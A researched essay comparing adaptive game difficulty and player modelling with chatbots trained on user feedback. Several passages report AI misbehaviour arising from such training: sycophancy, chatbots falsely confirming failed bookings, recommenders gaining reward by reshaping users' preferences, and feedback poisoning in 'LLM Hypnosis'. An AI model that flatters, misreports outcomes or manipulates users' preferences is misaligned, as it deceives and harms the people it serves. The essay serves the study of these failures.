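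These results show what training on feedback can do, but not how often real users are affected. Williams and colleagues chose four settings where they expected problems, and they call one of them unrealistic. Real vulnerable people may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones, although the researchers report that the result held even when the background didn't mention gullibility. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because anyone who can't see the error might thank the chatbot for a false confirmation.

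### Do people prefer flattery that serves them worse?

Experiments with real people have had mixed results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI.

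People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger for the imagined disputes. Harm from the flattery is harder to establish in the real conflicts, because the chatbot was given only one side and some participants may have been right. Still, training on their quality ratings would have rewarded the chatbot that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

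In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Someone who had only a log of these choices could tell which chatbot people wanted to talk to, but not whether they wanted company or advice.

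In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found much less reason to worry. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none.

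The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite effect on people's leanings. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect. It also made people enjoy the chatbot less and find it less useful, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

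These findings may be compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a less sycophantic one, and people preferred the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a more sycophantic one, and people preferred the typical one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery best, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots are already close to that amount. If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots much more flattering. But the amount people like best could be more than is good for them, especially in a quarrel with a friend. The studies also used different tasks, which might also explain the results. An experiment that tested several levels of sycophancy on both kinds of task would help to separate these explanations.

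Some people also fail to notice that sycophancy has hurt them and blame themselves instead, so they have no reason to give the chatbot a thumbs-down. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a problem-solving experiment, one participant thought they had done worse with a highly sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

Feedback from a real service shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and flagged conversations that could disempower users in ways they would later regret. These conversations were a small share of the total, but those that users rated got a thumbs-up more often than average. The study suggests that this could reflect a weakness of short-term ratings or users' lasting wish to let somebody else decide.

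### The case for using reactions

Developers have good reasons to use these signals anyway. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. A rater can judge whether a recipe is clear, but only someone who cooks it learns whether it works. Reactions also come from far more people and cost almost nothing to collect. Switching to paid raters wouldn't remove the problem of persuasive wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues found in people evaluating answers for an experiment.

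The people who react may not represent all users either. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot came disproportionately from conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonds with it, so someone who uses it to check a spreadsheet may never send one.

The strongest evidence for training on reactions comes from signs of dissatisfaction. Chai's largest gains in retention came from reward models used to avoid replies people would reject. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A complaint can be mistaken, but it often identifies a specific failure, whereas people give approval for many reasons.

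OpenAI has continued to use feedback from users. After withdrawing the update, it said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if user tests looked good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Some users were begging the company to keep GPT-4o. Their attachment is evidence of what they wanted, even if part of what they liked was the flattery.

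### How far the comparison with games goes

An adaptive game usually changes a few settings, such as how often neighbouring pieces share a colour, and the designer can list every change it might make. A chatbot can say almost anything, so training can raise its score in many more ways, including some that nobody thought to forbid, such as the early goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. A matchmaking system can treat players differently according to their recent results, but a chatbot can also use what people tell it about their worries, beliefs and weaknesses.

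The data also differ, because a game's servers record every round that everyone plays, while only a few users choose to give hearts or thumbs. Chai's record of whether people continued a conversation is closer to ordinary game telemetry and shares its weakness as a measure of enjoyment.

The most important difference between games and chatbots is what people use them for. Enjoyment is most of what players want from a puzzle game, so if easier boards make them happier, the designer has largely succeeded. People often ask chatbots for help with something outside the conversation, such as booking a flight. If a chatbot falsely confirms the booking, the user may give it a thumbs-up and not discover the mistake until they reach the airport, and the thumbs-up will still be in the training data.

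## What happens when the system changes the player it is measuring?

Adaptive systems can spoil their own data by changing what people do. A matchmaking system that gives everyone even matches makes their win rates similar. Players also improve, get bored or change their opinion of themselves while the game is measuring them. Some work out how the game adapts and start losing on purpose.

### Even matches make win rates uninformative

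Chess's Elo ratings predict results with this formula, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

A player rated 1200 who meets one rated 1800 has an expected score of 0.03. But if each plays only opponents with their own rating, both have an expected score of 0.5, and an analyst who sees only their win rates can't tell them apart. *Skill-Based Matchmaking for Competitive Games* (Yuksel, 2024) presents an algorithm that explicitly tries to give all players the same target win rate.

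The company running the game can estimate skill better, because it also knows who the opponents were. Someone who wins half their games against 1800-rated players is probably about as good as those players. Even matches are the best for measuring skill this way, because the information in one result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.03 for a match between the 1200 and 1800 players, where the result is nearly certain beforehand.

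However, these ratings only compare players with each other. If players rated 1800 all improve by the same amount and play only each other, they will still win half their games and their ratings will stay at 1800. Activision warns that simple rating methods can also drift or collapse when many new players arrive. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes a Microsoft rating system for online shooters that adds other evidence to wins and losses, including kills, experience, a tendency to quit and skill in other game modes. This evidence made the ratings significantly more accurate, although a player's kills also depend on the opponents.

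The effect of difficulty on enjoyment is harder to recover. Suppose players rate their enjoyment from 1 to 7 after each match. On one theory, every 100 points of a player's own skill adds 0.3 to the rating, and every 100 points of the opponent's skill subtracts 0.2. On another, every 100 points of the player's own skill adds 0.1, and the opponent's skill makes no difference. If players always face their equals, both theories predict that the 1800 player will rate matches 0.6 higher than the 1200 player. Only the first theory implies that players would enjoy weaker opponents more, but the company could record every match for years without learning which theory is right, even if it knew everyone's skill exactly.

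### Varying the difficulty at random

The company can find out by sometimes varying difficulty independently of skill. Before each of these matches, it could flip a coin to decide whether a player faces someone 100 points stronger or 100 points weaker. The first theory predicts that players will rate the matches against weaker opponents 0.4 higher, while the second predicts no difference. If ratings typically vary by about one point from match to match, 400 ratings would be enough to see a difference of 0.4 clearly.

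Players would win 64% of the matches against weaker opponents and 36% of those against stronger ones. They would still win half overall, and losing streaks would be no more common, because each new coin flip leaves the chance of winning the next match at 50%. The drawback is that fewer matches would be close.

Smaller variations affect each match less but require more data. With differences of 50 points instead of 100, the first theory predicts a gap of 0.2, and the company would need about 1,600 ratings to see it as clearly. If the harm from an uneven match grows with the square of the rating difference, each match does a quarter of the harm but the company needs four times as many matches, so the total harm is the same. A game with millions of players can at least spread that harm across so many people that hardly anyone notices.

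Small variations also can't show how players would respond to large ones. They could show whether slightly weaker opponents make matches more enjoyable, but not whether players would like to win 90% of the time. Larger changes can drive players away, as Activision's test of looser skill matching did.

### Skills and self-belief that change during play

A player's performance can change because they are tired, distracted, out of practice or trying new equipment. Activision wants its ratings to respond quickly to real changes without changing sharply after a few odd matches, but says these goals largely conflict.

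In the Elo system, ratings that respond faster to real changes in skill are also noisier. After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the designer chooses K. Suppose a player rated 1200 suddenly improves to a true level of 1400 and keeps facing opponents at their current rating. The rating takes about 16 matches to close half the gap with K = 32, and about 64 with K = 8. But when a player's true level isn't changing, luck alone typically moves the rating 53 points away from it with K = 32, and 26 points with K = 8. Yuksel criticises Elo and two later systems for noisy estimates and poor reactions to changing skill, and reports that a new method responds well to such changes.

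Adaptation can also change how good players think they are. In *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games*, Constant, Levieux and colleagues (2017) had people bet on whether they would win each challenge in three games. Players strongly underestimated how hard the hardest challenges were. Their gaming habits and attitude to risk had no detectable effect on these errors, so the bets probably didn't just reflect a taste for gambling.

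Constant and Levieux (2019), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*, then used the same betting method to compare adaptive difficulty with random difficulty in games that tested logic, movement and perception. They found that adaptation could make players highly overconfident. A likely reason is that players who fail and then succeed at a secretly easier challenge take the credit. Constant and Levieux suggest that this confidence boost may be part of why people like adaptive games.

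Overconfidence can also mislead an analyst about what players want. Player C in the earlier coin example kept trying for a coin they cared little about, because they overestimated their chance of reaching it. Adaptive difficulty could create more players like C, whose attempts make them look keener on coins than they are.

### Has the player changed, or just answered differently?

Players' taste for challenge probably changes with experience too, as Klimmt and colleagues suggested. The experienced players in Alexander and colleagues' study liked steadily rising difficulty more than the casual ones did, but the study compared different people, so it can't show that experience changed anyone's taste. Players who like rising difficulty may be more likely to keep playing until they are experienced.

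To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for moral choices. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

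On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to people's choices also became worse over time at predicting what the least stable participants would choose. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. The true rate of change may be higher, because only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks kept coming back, and they may have been unusually careful.

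Game researchers could use the same design to separate changes of taste from noise. A player who contradicts themselves 10% of the time both within and between sessions is probably just inconsistent. If the rate between sessions is 25%, something has probably changed. The designer still has to decide how to respond. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and think the answer depends on why the person changed. There is more reason to follow a new preference if the person has thought harder about the question than if they are tired, but choices alone may not show which it was.

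### Losing on purpose

Some players change their behaviour because they know how the system will respond. Call of Duty players talk about "reverse boosting", which Activision defines as artificially lowering your skill rating to get easier matches. According to Dot Esports, some players do it to dominate weaker opponents, and others do it to team up with less skilled friends who would struggle in the stronger player's usual matches.

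Under Elo with K = 32, an 1800-rated player who always faces equally rated opponents loses 16 points per defeat, so it takes 38 deliberate losses to fall below 1200. The player can then beat genuine 1200-rated opponents 97% of the time. But each win adds 16 points, so staying near 1200 means losing as many matches as they win. The player therefore has to deliberately lose nearly half their matches, which leaves them with a win rate of about 50%, the same as an honest player's.

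These players give up so many games to avoid even matches that their behaviour is unusually strong evidence they don't want them. The company can't just give them uneven matches, because that would make the game worse for their opponents.

Call of Duty's ratings depend on how players perform in a match, and Activision says it designs the performance measure to resist cheating. A simple ratio of kills to deaths would be easy to manipulate. A player with 10 kills and 5 deaths has a ratio of 2, but could lower it to 0.5 by blowing themselves up 15 times. If only deaths caused by enemies count, the ratio stays at 2. Players can still stand in the open and wait for someone to shoot them, so this rule slows reverse boosting but doesn't prevent it. Activision says it keeps revising its measures. A rating that also uses skill in other game modes, as TrueSkill 2 does, should be harder to fake, because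 the player would have to play badly in all of them.

Players have also found ways to get easier matches without playing badly themselves. Insider Gaming's *Activision Quietly Patches a Reverse Boosting Exploit in Black Ops 6* describes "2 boxing", in which a player keeps a second account with terrible statistics and joins its session to get into weaker lobbies. According to Insider Gaming, YouTubers and streamers had used it for years to produce impressive footage. Activision responded by restricting when players can join another player's session.

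The company could also punish reverse boosters, but its published rules are unclear about this. Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy* lists penalties such as bans, resetting a player's statistics and matching offenders only with each other. It defines "boosting" as exploiting the game to gain experience points, score or unlockable items, and doesn't mention deliberately losing, although it says its list of offences is incomplete. Punishment would be risky in any case, because someone who plays terribly for an evening may not be doing it on purpose.

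### Hidden ranks in arcade shooters

In single-player games, people can manipulate the difficulty without spoiling anyone else's match. Retro XP's *Past meets present*, a critic's history of arcade shooters, describes games that keep a hidden "rank" and become harder as it rises. In Namco's Xevious, an early example, enemies become faster and more aggressive the longer a player survives and the more they score. In RayForce, rank runs from 0 to 7, rising when the player survives and falling when they die.

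Battle Garegga, released in 1996, takes this much further. Firing, scoring, collecting power-ups and keeping spare lives all raise the rank. A player who does everything that usually counts as playing well will eventually face more bullets than anyone can dodge. Each death lowers the rank, so experts plan where to die, for example just before a difficult boss. They also skip weapon upgrades and use up their bombs.

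A system that treated every death as a sign of weakness would misread these players, since a planned death in Battle Garegga is a sign of expertise. Hiding the rank didn't prevent such play, because players worked out the rules by trial and error and published a detailed guide on a message board. The 2016 re-release shows the rank on a graph during play, so newcomers can see how their actions affect it. Players therefore partly choose the difficulty themselves, but they can't choose it independently of scoring, because they need points to earn the extra lives they plan to lose.

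### When changing people pays

A system can also do better on its own measure by changing what people want. Critics of recommendation systems made this argument before researchers applied it to AI assistants. A system rewarded for satisfying users can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues (2020) therefore argued for systems that optimise only for the immediate future. Carroll, Dragan and others (2022) proposed estimating how far a recommender shifts people's tastes from what they would have been without it, and penalising that shift.

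*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to AI systems in general. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one gives a reward of −100 by his current standards and changes him, so that each later one gives +100 by his new standards. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him gives a higher total than not converting him from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained on clicks optimise roughly this total.

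Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but it would also remove the incentive to avoid clickbait, which gets a reaction now but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Which preferences count | Main problem |
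|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any manipulation that ends in approval is fine |
| Those the person had at the start | People can't change their minds, and may end up miserable |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on this, and may still influence them badly |
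| Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how the person develops | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Those at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push people away from it |
| All of them: no version of the person may be worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

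Following the third answer can make people miserable because getting what they want may change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original wishes will keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second answer, because people judge a response after it has affected them. This fits the chatbots that learned to tell users a failed booking had succeeded.

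These toy examples show that each answer can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the developer knows exactly what people want and how that will change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes the problem look worse, since even perfect knowledge doesn't resolve it. The numbers that describe Bob could also describe a child who hates piano practice and is later glad that somebody insisted on it. Most people would object to the influence on Bob and accept the influence on the child, but nothing in the mathematics distinguishes them. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

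Later papers accept the problem and differ mainly over where to look for an answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't distinguish a system that merely satisfies stated preferences from one that gets approval by shaping those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than individuals, and asks how closely AI systems should follow a society's changing values.

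### Raters who exaggerate

People who give feedback to AI systems may also try to steer them, much as reverse boosters steer matchmaking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have a reason to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), who showed that when raters differ in ways the developer can't see, standard RLHF in effect combines their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count.

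With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three raters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is the worst and rank the options B, C, A, B wins by 7 points to 6.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that any method under which no rater can ever gain by lying will, in the worst case, give people at most 1/k of the benefit they could have had, where k is the number of raters. This follows from a classic theorem that any voting rule under which nobody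 can gain by lying must either always obey one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

Both results describe worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the second by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes the median for each feature of the system's behaviour. Suppose five people want a chatbot's formality to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5, and the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by claiming to want 10. The median is also 5, but that person cannot raise it, whatever they claim. The method works well if the developer can adjust each feature independently. With limited data it only approximately removes the incentive to lie, but it approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and answers grow.

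Developers could also use payments to encourage honest answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a scheme in which participants pay for the harm their answers do to everyone else, so exaggerating no longer benefits them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, weight each rater by the accuracy of their past answers. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy, and that the total loss from not knowing the best rater in advance grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds the average loss per round is about a tenth as large. The median does worse in their setting because it never gives the most accurate rater full weight. Kleine Buening and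 colleagues want to represent people with different tastes, whereas Hao and Duan want to find out who is right, so their results don't contradict each other.

Their method needs a way to check the answers. A navigation company can later check answers about traffic against road sensors, of which California has nearly 40,000, but no sensor can show whether somebody really preferred a friendlier reply.

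It is unclear how often people misreport their preferences to steer a model. Hao and Duan's real examples come from related problems, such as weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and online workers who lie about themselves to get better-paid tasks. But in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), dishonest feedback from some users changed a language model's answers for everyone, so the threat is realistic.

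Developers without an answer key can still test raters by varying the answers they show them, as a game company can vary a player's opponents. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives more weight to users who tend to pick the better model's answers. If the better model's answer is better 80% of the time, an attentive user should choose it in about 16 of 20 comparisons, and someone clicking at random in about 10. But an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style might also choose the better model's answer only 10 times, and would lose influence for having unusual taste.

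## Does a model of one player hold for other players and other games?

A model that assumes all players have the same tastes works poorly for players with unusual ones. Suppose half of a game's players most enjoy a difficulty of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half most enjoy 0.8. If an analyst asks players for their favourite difficulty and assumes that the answers vary around a single ideal, the best estimate of that ideal is the average, 0.5, which suits neither group. Collecting more answers will only make the analyst more confident in that estimate.

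The harm depends on how fussy the players are. Suppose each player's enjoyment, out of 10, follows a bell curve:

enjoyment = 10 × exp(−(difficulty − favourite)² / (2w²))

Here w is larger for more tolerant players. The table gives average enjoyment under three policies.

| | Everyone gets 0.2 | Everyone gets 0.5 | Everyone gets their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussy players (w = 0.15) | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10 |
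| Tolerant players (w = 0.4) | 6.6 | 7.5 | 10 |

If the players are fussy, the designer would do better to ignore half of them than to compromise. With this formula, 0.5 is the best single setting only if w is at least 0.3. Tailoring the setting to each group beats both policies, but the designer has to know which group each player belongs to. Researchers have usually tried to find this out by sorting players into types with a questionnaire or looking for clusters in telemetry.

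### Types from theory and questionnaires

Kirchner-Krath, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the theoretical basis of user types*, describe where the best-known typologies came from.

| Typology | Basis | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Bartle | Players' posts about early text-based online worlds | Achiever, Explorer, Socialiser, Killer |
| BrainHex | Neurobiology and research on game design | Achiever, Conqueror, Daredevil, Mastermind, Seeker, Socialiser, Survivor |
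| Hexad | Theories of motivation and designers' experience | Achiever, Disruptor, Free Spirit, Philanthropist, Player, Socialiser |

Hexad is meant for gamified systems, such as fitness apps that award badges. The others are meant for games.

In *Towards a Trait Model of Video Game Preferences*, Tondello, Valtchanov and colleagues (2018) re-examined the BrainHex survey, which had 50,423 respondents. If the seven types are real, people who agree with one Achiever statement should tend to agree with the others. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when the answers are unrelated and near 1 when they rise and fall together. A common minimum is 0.7. With three statements per type, BrainHex scored between 0.22 (Daredevil) and 0.52 (Survivor). Short questionnaires tend to score lower, but that doesn't explain much here, because the Achiever score of 0.29 implies an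 average correlation of only about 0.12 between answers to the three statements.

Tondello and colleagues kept 14 of the 21 statements and replaced the seven types with three traits: action, aesthetic and goal orientation. The new model is an improvement, although it narrowly missed the threshold they cite for a good fit. Its traits are also very broad. Goal orientation covers both picking up every collectible and running away from dangerous enemies, but many collectors presumably dislike being chased. *A Trait Model and Scale of Game Playing Preferences* tested a questionnaire for five traits on 332 people, starting with ten statements per trait and keeping the best five.

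Busch, Mattheiss and colleagues (2016), in *Player Type Models*, also found problems with BrainHex in two online studies of 592 and 243 people. Kirchner-Krath and colleagues report that only the Socialiser and Achiever types could be told apart reliably, and that people's results were not stable over time. In *Using Player Type Models for Personalized Game Design*, 51 people played a mobile game tailored to Masterminds and Seekers. According to Kirchner-Krath and colleagues, their types had no significant relationship with how they experienced the game. A study of 51 people could miss a modest effect, but a designer would need a fairly strong one to justify building separate versions.

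Kirchner-Krath and colleagues gave 877 people questionnaires for the three typologies in the table and for an older set of motives for playing online role-playing games. Only Hexad fitted the answers acceptably. They removed three types that they couldn't measure well, and the remaining 17 reduced to five overlapping factors: socialisation, escapism, achievement, reward pursuit and independence.

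The names of the types were misleading. BrainHex's Achiever corresponded to Hexad's Player, who wants rewards, while Hexad's Achiever corresponded to BrainHex's Conqueror, who wants strong opponents. A designer who switched from BrainHex to Hexad could give badges to "Achievers" who wanted stronger opponents.

Even a person's Hexad type may not last. Santos, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Do people's user types change over time?*, surveyed 74 people twice, six months apart, and found that 57 had changed their dominant type. That count overstates how unstable the types are, because a small change in scores can change the dominant type. Each type is scored from 4 to 28, so someone who scores 26 as an Achiever and 25 as a Philanthropist can change type by moving one point on each scale. The researchers also treated ties as separate types, so going from "Achiever" to "Achiever and Philanthropist"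 counted as a change. The two surveys were in spring and autumn 2020, when the pandemic may have changed what people wanted from games and apps.

Most of this instability would disappear if designers used the scores instead of the labels, as Kirchner-Krath and colleagues recommend. They also cite an experiment in which adapting a system to each person's highest Hexad score increased enjoyment. So the questionnaires contain some useful information about taste, even if the types are not distinct kinds of people.

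### Clusters in Tomb Raider

Designers can group players by how they play, without using questionnaires. *Player Modeling using Self-Organization in Tomb Raider* (Drachen, Canossa and Yannakakis, 2009) did this for Tomb Raider: Underworld, a game of climbing, puzzles and occasional fighting. The researchers described each player by six numbers: completion time, total deaths, requests for help with puzzles, and the shares of deaths caused by falls, by opponents and by hazards such as traps. A self-organising map, a kind of neural network, then placed players with similar numbers close together on a grid. The researchers looked for crowded areas separated by empty space and found four.

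| Group | Players | How they played |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 122 | Very fast, with few deaths, mainly from hazards |
| Solvers | 270 | Slow, with many falls and hardly any requests for help |
| Pacifists | 641 | Faster than average, killed mainly by opponents |
| Runners | 245 | Very fast, with many deaths from opponents and hazards |

Another 87 players fell on the borders between groups.

Drachen and colleagues named the clusters after seeing them, and "Pacifist" implies a wish to avoid fighting that the data don't show. These players died mostly in fights, which some may have disliked but others may have loved and been bad at. The researchers suggest using the groups to adjust the game during play, for example by changing the difficulty of jumps. Easier jumps would reduce the Solvers' falls, but someone who spends 20 hours on a climbing game without asking for help may want the jumps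 unchanged.

The sample was also unusual because it included only the 1,365 players who had finished the game, about 5% of the 25,240 the researchers had data on. Players who gave up in frustration were not in any group, though a designer might most want to help them. The number of groups is uncertain too, because another clustering method gave three, four or five, depending on where the researchers set the cut-off.

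### Artificial players with chosen goals

Designers can also begin with the goals and see what behaviour follows. Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2016), in *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making*, built "procedural personas", artificial players whose goals the designer sets with numerical weights. Their game, MiniDungeons, has small mazes containing monsters, treasure and healing potions. All five personas earn 0.5 points for reaching the exit and lose a little for each step. The Monster Killer also earns a point per monster and the Treasure Collector a point per treasure. The Survivalist loses a point for dying, the Runner loses twice as much for each step, and the Exit persona has no further goals. An evolutionary program then finds a way of playing that scores well on each persona's weights.

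The researchers compared the personas with 380 recorded games from 38 people who each played ten levels. They also evolved "clones" to copy individual people. To measure agreement on actions, they recreated every moment of a person's game and checked whether the artificial player would make the same next move. A tactical measure compared what the person and the artificial player would go for next, such as a particular potion, and a strategic measure compared their totals for the whole level.

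| Measure | Agreement of best persona | Agreement of best type of clone | Games that the Treasure Collector matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.75 | 0.77 | 326 of 380 |
| Tactics | 0.62 | 0.66 | 325 of 380 |
| Strategy | 0.77 | 0.72 | 221 of 380 |

Holmgård and colleagues conclude that a few personas invented by designers can represent players about as well as clones can. The comparison is biased towards the personas, however, because for each game the researchers picked whichever of the five best matched what the player had done, whereas they tested each clone on a level left out of its training data. Still, the personas' five sets of weights reproduced much of what 38 people did, which is useful to a designer who wants to test a new level before anybody has played it.

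A good match is much weaker evidence of what a person wanted. Treasure in MiniDungeons only raises a counter, and players began every level with full health, so they gave up little by collecting it. People who wanted to explore the maze or finish everything would have picked it up too. The match also depends on the measure. In the same set of games, the Exit persona was the best match for 20 when the researchers compared actions and for 71 when they compared totals. A match shows that a set of weights is enough to produce similar behaviour, but other weights might do just as well. A level where players lost health by collecting treasure would be a better test of who really wanted it.

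*Playtesting* (2021) also objects that a persona's weights stay the same throughout the game, whereas a person might hunt monsters for an hour, get bored and start collecting treasure. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, point out that reward weights can't directly represent a known player either, because nobody knows that player's weights. They instead trained artificial players to match target statistics, such as aggression and mobility, which a designer can take from as little as one recorded game. The match was closest for statistics about scoring and weaker for cooperation and mobility. This method copies a style of play without identifying the wishes behind it. But a designer who changes the rules needs to know those wishes, because the player may play differently under the new rules.

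### From one game to another

Racing games have no jumping deaths to count, so a model that has to work in several games needs more general inputs. *Towards General Models of Player Experience* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) tested how much accuracy a model loses in a new game. It used 995 sessions by 122 people who played nine two-minute games and recorded how their arousal changed. The model had to predict whether arousal in each three-second period was above or below its average so far in the session. The researchers trained the model on two games from a genre and tested it on the third game, with new players.

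The researchers compared detailed inputs, such as the health of the player's opponents, with 13 general ones, such as time passed, score and the number of keys pressed. The table shows four of the nine games. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test game | Trained on the same game, detailed inputs | Trained on two other games, detailed inputs | Trained on two other games, general inputs |
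|---|---|---|---|
| Heist! (shooter) | 79.4% | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Shootout (shooter) | 85.8% | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| Run'N'Gun (platformer) | 79.5% | 62.1% | 74.6% |
| TinyCars (racing) | 64.8% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

With detailed inputs, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in Heist! and more than half in Run'N'Gun. With general inputs, it lost almost none of it in most games.

The models may have carried over because two-minute arcade games follow a similar pattern, more than because of anything the models captured about the players. The two most important inputs were time passed and score, and score also tends to rise with time. These games become more intense as they go on, so a model can do well by predicting that people will be more excited later. A baseline that uses only elapsed time would therefore be a tougher comparison than chance. Melhart and colleagues acknowledge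 that their models might not work for long commercial games, where tension rises and falls.

Pinitas, Makantasis and Yannakakis (2024), in *Across-Game Engagement Modelling via Few-Shot Learning*, used video clips from 30 commercial shooters, labelled by viewers who recorded how engaged they felt. A conventional model learns one distinction between high and low engagement for all the games. They instead gave each game its own "high" and "low" categories, and trained models to learn new categories from one or five labelled examples of each. These models were significantly more accurate than conventional ones in the vast majority of tests. This suggests that an engaging moment looks different from game to game, even within one genre, and that a model needs at least a few labels from each new game. However, the labels came from viewers, and a puzzle that looks dull to a viewer may absorb the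 person solving it.

### Raters who disagree

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons face the averaging problem too. Suppose 60% of raters are experts who like a brief answer best, a detailed one second and a very long one least. The other 40% are beginners who like the detailed answer best, the very long one second and the brief one least. The developer doesn't record which raters are experts, and collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers.

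Experts and beginners both prefer the detailed answer to the very long one, so it wins every comparison between the two. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. When the developer fits the Bradley–Terry rule to these results, the detailed answer gets the highest reward, about 0.3 points above the brief one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people will prefer the detailed answer to the brief one, but only 40% do. If the developer had left out the very long answer, the brief one would have received the highest reward.

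The detailed answer may be a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But nobody decided that the chatbot should look for compromises, or that an answer few people want should affect which of the other two wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information about raters "hidden context", a term that also covers differences in the instructions raters received. They found that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, which explains why the detailed answer wins here, as it has the most Borda points.

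They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The brief answer would get a wide range because some raters love it and others dislike it, so the developer would see a disagreement that the average hides. The range wouldn't show which answer a particular user wants.

### A reward model for each person

A personalised reward model tries to learn that. The simplest kind resembles a procedural persona, with a set of qualities that is the same for everybody and weights that differ between people:

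reward for this person = w₁ × quality 1 + w₂ × quality 2 + …

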